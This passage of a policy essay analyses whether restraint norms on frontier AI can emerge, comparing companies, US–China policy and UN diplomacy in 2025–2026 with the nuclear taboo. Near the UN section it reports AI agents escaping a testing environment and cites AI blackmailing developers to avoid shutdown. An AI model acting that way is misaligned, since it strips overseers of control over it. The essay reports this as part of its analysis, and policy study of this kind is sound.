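No outsider can stop a company from changing a voluntary promise. Amodei therefore asks for a law, because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Companies can argue that they should revise their frameworks as they learn more about the risks. Anthropic's first framework covered models far weaker than today's, and keeping every rule in it would have been foolish. But learning more should sometimes lead a company to tighten its most demanding promises, and the revisions of 2025 and 2026 loosened them.

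Public promises might still bind companies through rhetorical entrapment, as the disarmament talks bound the superpowers. A company that has said publicly that its technology could be catastrophic will find it awkward to release a dangerous model and call it ordinary. So far, companies have suffered little for backing down. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, and it still had a record share sale in November. Few people read a safety framework closely enough to notice that it has changed.

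### Telling a norm from a convenient policy

A company may hold a model back because it believes release would be wrong, or because it is short of chips, afraid of lawsuits or still fixing the product. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart until circumstances change, so the most useful evidence is what a company does when a rival releases something comparable. Google kept its conversational model LaMDA from the public for well over a year, partly out of concern for its reputation. This caution suited Google while it had no competitor, but less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, it gave users access to a chatbot based on LaMDA.

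Reactions to a breach would also help show whether a norm exists. If one did, employees and rival companies would condemn a firm that deliberately deployed a forbidden capability, and the firm would offer excuses. Reactions to the incidents of 2026 are not clear evidence of a norm, because those incidents were accidents, and people can deplore an accident without agreeing that anyone should give up the capability behind it.

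Private records would be even better evidence. The equivalent of Dulles's complaints about the nuclear taboo would be an executive complaining to colleagues that they could not release a finished, profitable model because their own staff or other companies would think it wrong. Embedded evaluators might hear such a conversation, or a court case might make one public.

VandeHei and Allen describe a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Amodei has confirmed parts of the report. This reported belief, shared by employees of rival companies, is the nearest thing so far to a norm of restraint and much closer to one than any framework, though most of these employees are still helping to build the models.

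Anthropic's delay will be an early test of restraint by AI companies. Amodei has said the company will postpone training beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If its rivals release stronger models in the meantime, a further delay would hurt Anthropic more than the first did.

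## The United States and China as makers of restraint on AI

A company can change its promises, and its rivals can ignore them, but the American and Chinese governments can compel the companies in their countries, which include nearly all the leading AI developers. Either government could order companies to withhold a capability, or set a precedent by restraining itself, as Truman did. The two could also criticize each other's use of AI, as the superpowers did over the bomb, until both found the criticism hard to ignore. So far, most of their actions have restrained others rather than themselves.

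### From nuclear launch to military AI

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reported that this was the first time China had made this statement. Biden's officials already followed the rule, and *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes Biden restating it that autumn.

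The pledge did not require either government to give anything up. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would ever let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions, though secret projects would not have appeared among them.

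The pledge has outlasted Biden's presidency. In its defence act for 2025, Congress called for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) described a growing international consensus on this. Donald Trump and Xi have since gone further. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence "should not be allowed to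 be autonomous for major military actions".

This rule could require both armed forces to give up real military advantages, because they are investing heavily in AI for conventional war. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, using AI to help track and sort possible targets. China is developing AI-coordinated drone swarms. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The two leaders also discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A commander could therefore claim to comply by calling an attack minor or the software ordinary, or by having an officer approve hundreds of targets at once.

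### Orders to American companies

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump abolished a mandatory safety review that Biden had introduced for powerful AI models. On 2 June 2026, he signed an executive order that PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes as a voluntary version of much the same review. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that he had withdrawn an earlier draft amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive.

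Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized a mandatory licence for new models.

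Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had gone on general release that week, and Mythos 5 was a more capable version available only to selected customers. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

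David Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

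The government soon let some American organizations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and the models were available again the next day. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July.

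The June order to Anthropic is the best evidence so far that a government can stop a frontier model quickly. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and they lost it within hours. So Carlsmith's "brakes" already partly exist, at least for models that a company keeps on its own computers.

A norm also requires people to know what they should not do, and the administration has told them very little. Its letter to Anthropic did not specify the danger. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it. The Center fears that a president could use such secret powers to reward friends and punish critics. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's case-by-case interventions as a "shadow AI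 policy". A company that wanted to behave well could not tell from these interventions which capability to hold back.

Congress could turn these interventions into a public rule. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing by executive order without an existing law to support it. Anthropic, which wants such a rule, complained that the June order did not follow a transparent process set out in law.

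### China's export draft

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover installing restricted models abroad but would not cover foreigners' use of them through a website or app. The American order to Anthropic did cover such remote use.

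The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. China's commerce ministry said that preventing misuse was one of its aims and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

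Neither the American release controls nor the Chinese draft limits what the government imposing them may do with AI.

| Measure | Whom it restrains | What the governments themselves give up |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Both governments | Letting AI decide on nuclear use, which neither was planning |
| US executive order, June 2026 | American developers, if they take part | Nothing, and the US government gets early access |
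| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic and its foreign users, and in practice all its users | Nothing, under the terms of the order |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Chinese exporters and their foreign customers | Nothing |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Both governments | Autonomous AI in major military actions, if they carry it out |

Truman's order of August 1945 restrained his own armed forces and set an example that other governments could follow. But other governments learn from export controls that a capability is valuable enough to withhold, which gives them more reason to build their own. A Lawfare article on the June order argues that American controls on advanced chips may have had this effect, since the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the controls were getting stricter. The gap might have narrowed faster without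 the controls, but they clearly did not persuade China to do without advanced AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

As a condition of working with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes" (quoted in HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. When the Commerce Department acted in June, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, boasted of having already "kicked" Anthropic out of the building "forever".

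The government made the designation under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each version. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

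The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and an army cannot depend on a supplier that might change or withdraw its software during a war. The Pentagon's refusal to rule out a use of the software also does not prove that it planned that use.

But a promise to obey the law cannot replace a norm, because norms matter most for acts that the law allows. The Eisenhower administration considered the use of nuclear weapons lawful, and the taboo restrained it anyway. If the appeals ruling stands, other companies will know that they can lose government business by asking for more than a promise to obey the law. That would discourage them from selling a model with conditions attached, though they could still withhold it altogether.

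### Could the two governments shame each other?

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address its risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the 1950s, too, the country that was behind in nuclear weapons called for limits, and the country that was ahead resisted them. China has a similar interest in calling for limits on AI, since a cap on the most capable models would bind American companies first and give Chinese companies time to catch up.

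The Soviet Union, though, condemned one easily recognized act, the use of a weapon it depended on less than the West did. Xi's phrase about human control is a general principle, and China wants AI for its own armed forces. China also has a commercial interest in AI that the Soviet Union did not have in atomic bombs. Chinese companies are winning foreign users, and their government has little reason to frighten potential customers about AI. On OpenRouter, a platform that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese models with downloadable weights grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026, though one platform isn't the whole market.

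The sharpest accusations are about who benefits from AI. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two countries remain at odds over AI chips and export controls.

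Someone who believed the American accusation might switch from a Chinese model to an American one with the same abilities. By contrast, people who accepted the Stockholm Appeal also had reason to object to Soviet first use. An accusation can help create a norm only if it would apply equally to the accuser. China would have more reason to make that kind of accusation if it fell so far behind that it no longer hoped to match American models.

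Either government could still be bound by statements it did not mean, as both superpowers were in the disarmament talks. The Center for American Progress has already quoted Trump's promise of no mandatory licensing against him, though this has not made the administration publish its framework. Bessent's statement may prove more awkward, because opponents in Congress and Beijing could quote it if American forces let AI carry out a major attack on its own. They could also ask why the Pentagon punished a company for wanting a written promise about autonomous weapons. Officials would probably answer that an autonomous weapon used in a small attack is not a "major military action".

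Trump has openly rejected global rules on AI, so others have little to hold him to. Unlike Eisenhower's government, he doesn't seem to fear blame for refusing such rules. Xi has made more statements that others could hold him to. Chinese courts and newspapers are unlikely to try, but foreign governments could do so if he wanted their support badly enough.

### Reassuring a rival

Human control of AI would not reassure a government that feared what the humans in charge might do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what might happen if China or another rival believed that AI was about to give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the power to get its way on everything indefinitely. The rival might start a preventive war to stop this, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange. Such an advantage may be impossible, because the United States would have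 to be able to withstand any retaliation, but a rival could still act on a mistaken fear of it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is.

Patell and Guest propose that the United States commit in advance not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. The commitment would still allow it to build powerful AI. But it would be hard to make credible, because a government that secretly wanted to dominate its rivals would make the same promise to gain time.

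A simple game shows how large the penalty would have to be for a government to keep a promise not to dominate its rival. Suppose an aggressive government would gain *V* from domination and lose *m* for breaking its word. It gets *V* − *m* if it breaks the promise and zero if it keeps it, so it has a reason to keep the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If domination were worth 100 and the penalty were 30, the government would gain 70 by breaking its word.

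Spending money in advance to prove good intentions does not help. The money is gone whatever the government does later, so it ends up with *V* − *m* if it dominates and −*m* if it does not, and dominating always leaves it better off. An aggressive government would gladly spend the money, since it has the most to gain from calming its rival.

Powerful AI makes both penalties and promises less reliable. A country that AI had made immensely rich and strong might not care about a fine or a damaged reputation that would deter it today. Its intentions could also change with a new president, or as the current one got used to more power.

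Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures.

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | The rival can see whether American aims are changing | Promises cost nothing to make |
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that define how models should behave | Models would refuse to help destroy another state | Training does not reliably make models obey, and officials could change the documents |
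| Limits built into AI chips | Models would lack certain dangerous abilities | The technology may be years away, and ordinary research could still produce new weapons |
| Officials with a record of restraint | They seem less likely to order an attack | They may change their minds or leave office |
| More oversight by Congress of first strikes and secret weapons | A president would face objections before acting | A quick attack without soldiers might fall outside the legal definition |
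| American chips kept in another country | The United States could use them remotely, but would lose them if it attacked | The loss might be too small to matter, or American forces might seize them back |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | They are useless for a first strike | Either side might fool the sensors, and America could keep other weapons |
| Automatic shutdown of key American systems after a first strike | The punishment does not depend on anyone's courage | An enemy might fake the trigger |

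The last three measures would need major technical work, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. For the limits on models, a rival would also have to be sure that no undisclosed model existed without them, which might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States. A model that obeyed the limits might still help build a successor that did not.

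Patell and Guest are more hopeful that partial reassurance could prevent a war if the rival is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the United States will get it or would use it for conquest. They are probably right, but a rival with such doubts is already less likely to attack. Reassurance measures would matter most for a government close to deciding on war, and few of the less demanding ones seem strong enough to change its mind.

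American policy in 2026 has mostly moved away from restraint. Trump's June order commits the government to enhancing "our global AI dominance", and the tests it relies on are classified. The Pentagon also rejected limits on Claude that were much narrower than a rule protecting the survival of foreign states. To include respect for sovereignty in a model's instructions, officials would have to let the model refuse some of their own orders.

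A public promise and a requirement to consult Congress before a first strike might be easier places to start, but both depend on how other people react. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it. Voters and allies would punish a broken promise only if enough of them already thought it wrong to use AI to destroy another country's independence.

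## Other states, the United Nations and the public as makers of restraint on AI

Very few countries can build a frontier AI model, but nearly all use such models, may be harmed when one goes wrong, and have a vote at the United Nations. Most of the countries and people objecting to nuclear weapons in the 1950s had no such weapons either, but Eisenhower's officials still had to take them into account. Scientists had given the objectors evidence of harm that ordinary people cared about. The objectors also had a moral charge that governments felt obliged to answer, and years of disarmament talks that kept the subject under discussion even when delegates agreed on nothing.

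In some ways, outsiders have an easier start with AI than they had with nuclear weapons. In 1950 Jamil Baroody had to approach Eleanor Roosevelt to pass on the views of the "little countries". At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The heads of several AI companies also say openly that their technology is dangerous, whereas Dulles denied that small nuclear weapons were special at all.

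### The votes on autonomous weapons

UN members agree most widely about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Austria introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on them in 2023, with co-sponsors from several regions, according to Atlas of Wars. The disarmament committee approved it by 164 votes to 5. Russia voted against it, as did India, which had once led the campaign against nuclear tests.

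The full UN General Assembly passed a second resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In committee, support fell from 161 votes in 2024 to 156 in 2025, when 5 states voted against and 8 abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The United States, which had supported the first resolution, was one of the five opponents. The latest resolution had 163 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

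These resolutions are only recommendations. Governments have been discussing binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. In November 2026 more than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Brazil, Mexico and Panama, pushed for a treaty within a year (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*, 2026). But Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). After an all-night session, the delegates settled on 21 November for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains undecided. They have until 2028 to do so (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

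Canada faced the same obstacle with landmines in 1996 and took the negotiations elsewhere. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do that too, but they would have a harder time persuading defence ministries. The Red Cross was able to argue that mines had little military value, whereas armies are relying on AI targeting in several wars.

Still, the moral objection to autonomous weapons is as simple as "ban the bomb". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, calls it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill. The principle seems to be gaining support even among governments that resist a treaty. The day before the Geneva talks ended, Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Western delegates took a similar position in 1961, when they told the sponsors of resolution 1653 that they shared the sponsors'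 aims and disagreed only about the method. However, a treaty on weapons would not cover a civilian model that helps to build its own successor.

### A UN forum without a rule

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to deal with AI more generally. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts from different regions, according to UN India. The United States opposed their appointment and lost the vote by 117 to 2. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. It was the first discussion of AI anywhere for 111 of the countries taking part, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

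At the opening of the first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, UN Secretary-General Guterres complained that societies had become the subjects of an unplanned experiment to which they had never agreed (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). African governments made a similar complaint about French nuclear tests. The argument is useful to countries with no AI industry because they need no technical expertise to object that they never gave their consent.

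The panel could become a rival source of facts, as independent scientists did after 1954. In June it warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, either by itself or through human misuse, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). But the panel cannot examine an unreleased model unless a company lets it, whereas anyone with a laboratory could measure strontium in a baby tooth.

Countries can document one kind of harm themselves. In a brief published in November, the panel noted that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. Any government with a few trained testers could check a released model in its own languages and publish the results. But evidence that a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Yoruba would probably lead people to demand a better chatbot, and only indirectly to demand that companies leave some capability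 unused.

Volker Türk, the UN high commissioner for human rights, has come close to naming a bright line for AI. On 7 September 2026 he asked the countries that host AI companies or supply them to agree on red lines for what AI must never be allowed to do. He said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment that summer. By Türk's standard they should not have been in use, but outsiders can apply that standard only when a company or a victim reports the behaviour.

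Nine days later, Guterres dismissed isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would help countries build their own safety systems and was "not a treaty" and "not regulation".

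A framework like this might spread good testing practices, but it doesn't specify which uses of AI should be off limits. Resolution 1653 was also non-binding, but it explicitly condemned the use of nuclear weapons, and governments had to vote on it. The framework may also lose momentum when Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

The disarmament talks constrained the superpowers partly because both kept sending delegations with proposals. The United States sent a senior diplomat to Barbados, but Trump has rejected global rules, so his government has made few promises there that others could hold it to. AI companies are easier to hold to their word because they have made many promises. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that companies must be held accountable too, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

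### What middle powers have signed

Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September 2026. It asks for mandatory testing before deployment and for evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

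The French president, Emmanuel Macron, went further in one respect by getting companies to sign as well. The governments of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain endorsed his Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not endorse it, although Bessent joined the discussion by video. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 government leaders and 11 leaders of AI companies.

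The signatories promised outside evaluation, shared alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut models down. They did not agree on what level of risk would be too high, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the matters needing immediate results, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves it out of the same sentence. The difference may be only a late edit, but verification would show whether companies were keeping their promises.

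Macron also proposed barring companies from a market unless they accept the Call's principles. Non-nuclear states never had this kind of leverage, because nobody sold them nuclear weapons. An AI company that lost access to Europe would lose many customers. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to have power after the sale too. She said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale".

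Barbados is too small a market to impose such a condition alone, so it would need to act with other buyers. All of them would have to turn down any supplier offering a cheaper model with fewer conditions. A kill switch protects a country from a model it has bought, but does not stop the company from using the same model at home.

### Restraint, access or both

Governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America mostly want both restraint on AI and access to it, and often seem to want access more. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors, and then a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which had more than 140. At the Barbados summit, Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants asked for help keeping frontier models under human control and for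 shared regional pools of AI chips.

The first signatories of the Norwegian–Finnish call suggest which states care most about restraint. Of the 20 states, 11 were European, two were African (Kenya and South Africa) and none were Latin American. The call says stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI, which probably made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign. Poorer countries also have a practical reason to care about safety. Gill pointed out that low-income countries have six teams for responding to computer security incidents, while rich countries have about 500.

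Nuclear diplomacy once combined restraint with access. In December 1953, while his officials were trying to make small nuclear weapons seem ordinary, Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology, which opened in 1957. The Nonproliferation Treaty then made the exchange explicit. Non-nuclear states promised not to build bombs and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognized their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promised them help with it.

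The exchange of peaceful nuclear technology for restraint was always less straightforward than it looked. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, and many poorer members of the treaty got less help with nuclear power than they had hoped.

A similar exchange over AI would be harder to arrange, partly because inspectors could not easily separate peaceful uses from harmful ones. Most countries also have less to offer. Egypt or Sweden could plausibly have built a bomb, so their promise not to was worth something, but a country like Barbados has no frontier model to give up. Countries can also already download capable Chinese models for free, without promising anything.

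They may therefore object more to some rules than to others. A rule about who may hold powerful models would look like the Nonproliferation Treaty, which India refused to join because it exempted five states. A ban on releasing models that help novices make biological weapons would apply to everyone. Countries with weak health systems would suffer badly in an epidemic, so their governments have good reason to support such a ban, as long as it isn't used as an excuse to withhold ordinary models from them.

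### Appeals for red lines and a prohibition

Two public appeals in 2025 asked for much more than governments have signed. One was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced at the General Assembly that September. More than 200 prominent people backed it at the start, including ten Nobel laureates and some employees of leading AI companies. They wanted governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but with less than four weeks left, governments have agreed on none.

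In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

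| Initiative | Who made it | What it would forbid if everyone obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian–Finnish call | Governments | Deploying a frontier model without testing it first |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies | No particular capability |
| UN risk framework | Secretary-general | No particular capability, in outline so far |
| Red lines call | Scientists, politicians and campaigners | Uses for governments to choose, with autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons among the examples |
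| Superintelligence statement | Campaigners, with scientists and public figures | Developing superintelligence until both conditions are met |

Like the Stockholm Appeal, the superintelligence statement is short and makes a simple demand. It drew more than 100,000 signatures, far fewer than the Stockholm Appeal's hundreds of millions, but nobody had to meet a quota and no foreign government was behind it. Both Susan Rice and Steve Bannon signed it, so opponents cannot dismiss it as one party's propaganda.

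However, it is unclear which models the demand would cover. A company could deny that its newest model was superintelligent, and experts would disagree about whether it was. Someone would also have to judge whether the demand's two conditions had been met. The red lines call is clearer in that some of its examples are specific acts that people could recognize, but it leaves the final choice of red lines to governments, which have not made one.

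Campaigners have since built a wider coalition. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. They also include Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence. By the end of 2025, ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Another group has called for a worldwide halt to frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

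Groups of teachers, actors and churchgoers have members, meetings and newsletters, which the scientists of 1945 lacked. But their worries differ. An actor may want to stop a studio from copying her voice, and a parent may want to keep a child away from a chatbot. Both could get what they want while AI companies keep building more powerful models.

### What polls and elections show

Polls find plenty of unease about AI, though the results depend on the wording. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Across 25 countries that spring, the share who were more concerned was typically 34 per cent, but it was only 16 per cent in South Korea. This variation may be one reason governments differ over how much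 they want restraint.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop it as fast as possible. In a Future of Life Institute survey that autumn, 64 per cent of respondents said "superhuman AI" should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible.

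The 64 per cent combines people who want to wait with people who never want superhuman AI, and the poll came from a group campaigning for a ban. Gallup's question included a drawback, slower development, but not one that most people would feel. In surveys on nuclear weapons, many Americans supported an attack once they read that it would work and save soldiers' lives. Support for restraint on AI might fall in the same way if people thought it meant losing a new cancer drug or letting China take the lead. Support might also have risen since the incidents of 2026, which happened after all these polls.

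The American midterm elections of November 2026 show better how strongly people feel about AI. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the publication Transformer (2026), concluded that AI had decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. Transformer considered strong AI laws much more likely under the new Democratic Congress, although President Trump would still have to sign them.

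Concern about electricity bills could help build a norm of restraint on AI, as concern about radioactive fallout in milk did for nuclear weapons. In the late 1960s, residents who did not want missile interceptors in their suburbs gave members of Congress a reason to read the experts' objections. Opponents of data centres could give legislators a similar reason to read AI safety researchers' objections. But they could also lose interest once their grievance was resolved, as many protesters did when nuclear tests moved underground. If AI companies paid for their own power stations, they could stop driving up electricity bills without giving up any AI capability.

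### The argument that a pause would do harm

Opponents of a slowdown also make a moral accusation. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and other causes. Guterres unintentionally supports this argument when he says that AI, if people use it well and share it widely, could "compress decades of development into years". A delay would do the most harm in countries with few doctors and teachers, whose governments he is asking to support a framework.

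Whether a pause in AI development would save lives overall depends heavily on the size of the danger. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose faster AI would prevent one death in a hundred and a pause delayed this by a year. Then 600,000 people would die whom AI would have saved. With 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives on average than were lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.007 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the pause would have to reduce that chance by about 0.7 points. Both figures count only people alive today, and someone who believes AI risk is serious would think a well-used year could easily achieve either reduction.

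In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose doubts that a pause would reduce the danger at all. Belrose argues that safety researchers learn most from working on the strongest models, so a halt would slow them down too. Belrose adds that countries that ignored the pause would gain ground, and that chips would keep improving during it, which could make progress dangerously sudden when it ended. Amodei accepts the point about safety research for 2023, but not for today's models. The worry about other countries is harder to answer without a way to verify what they are doing. Business leaders are also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

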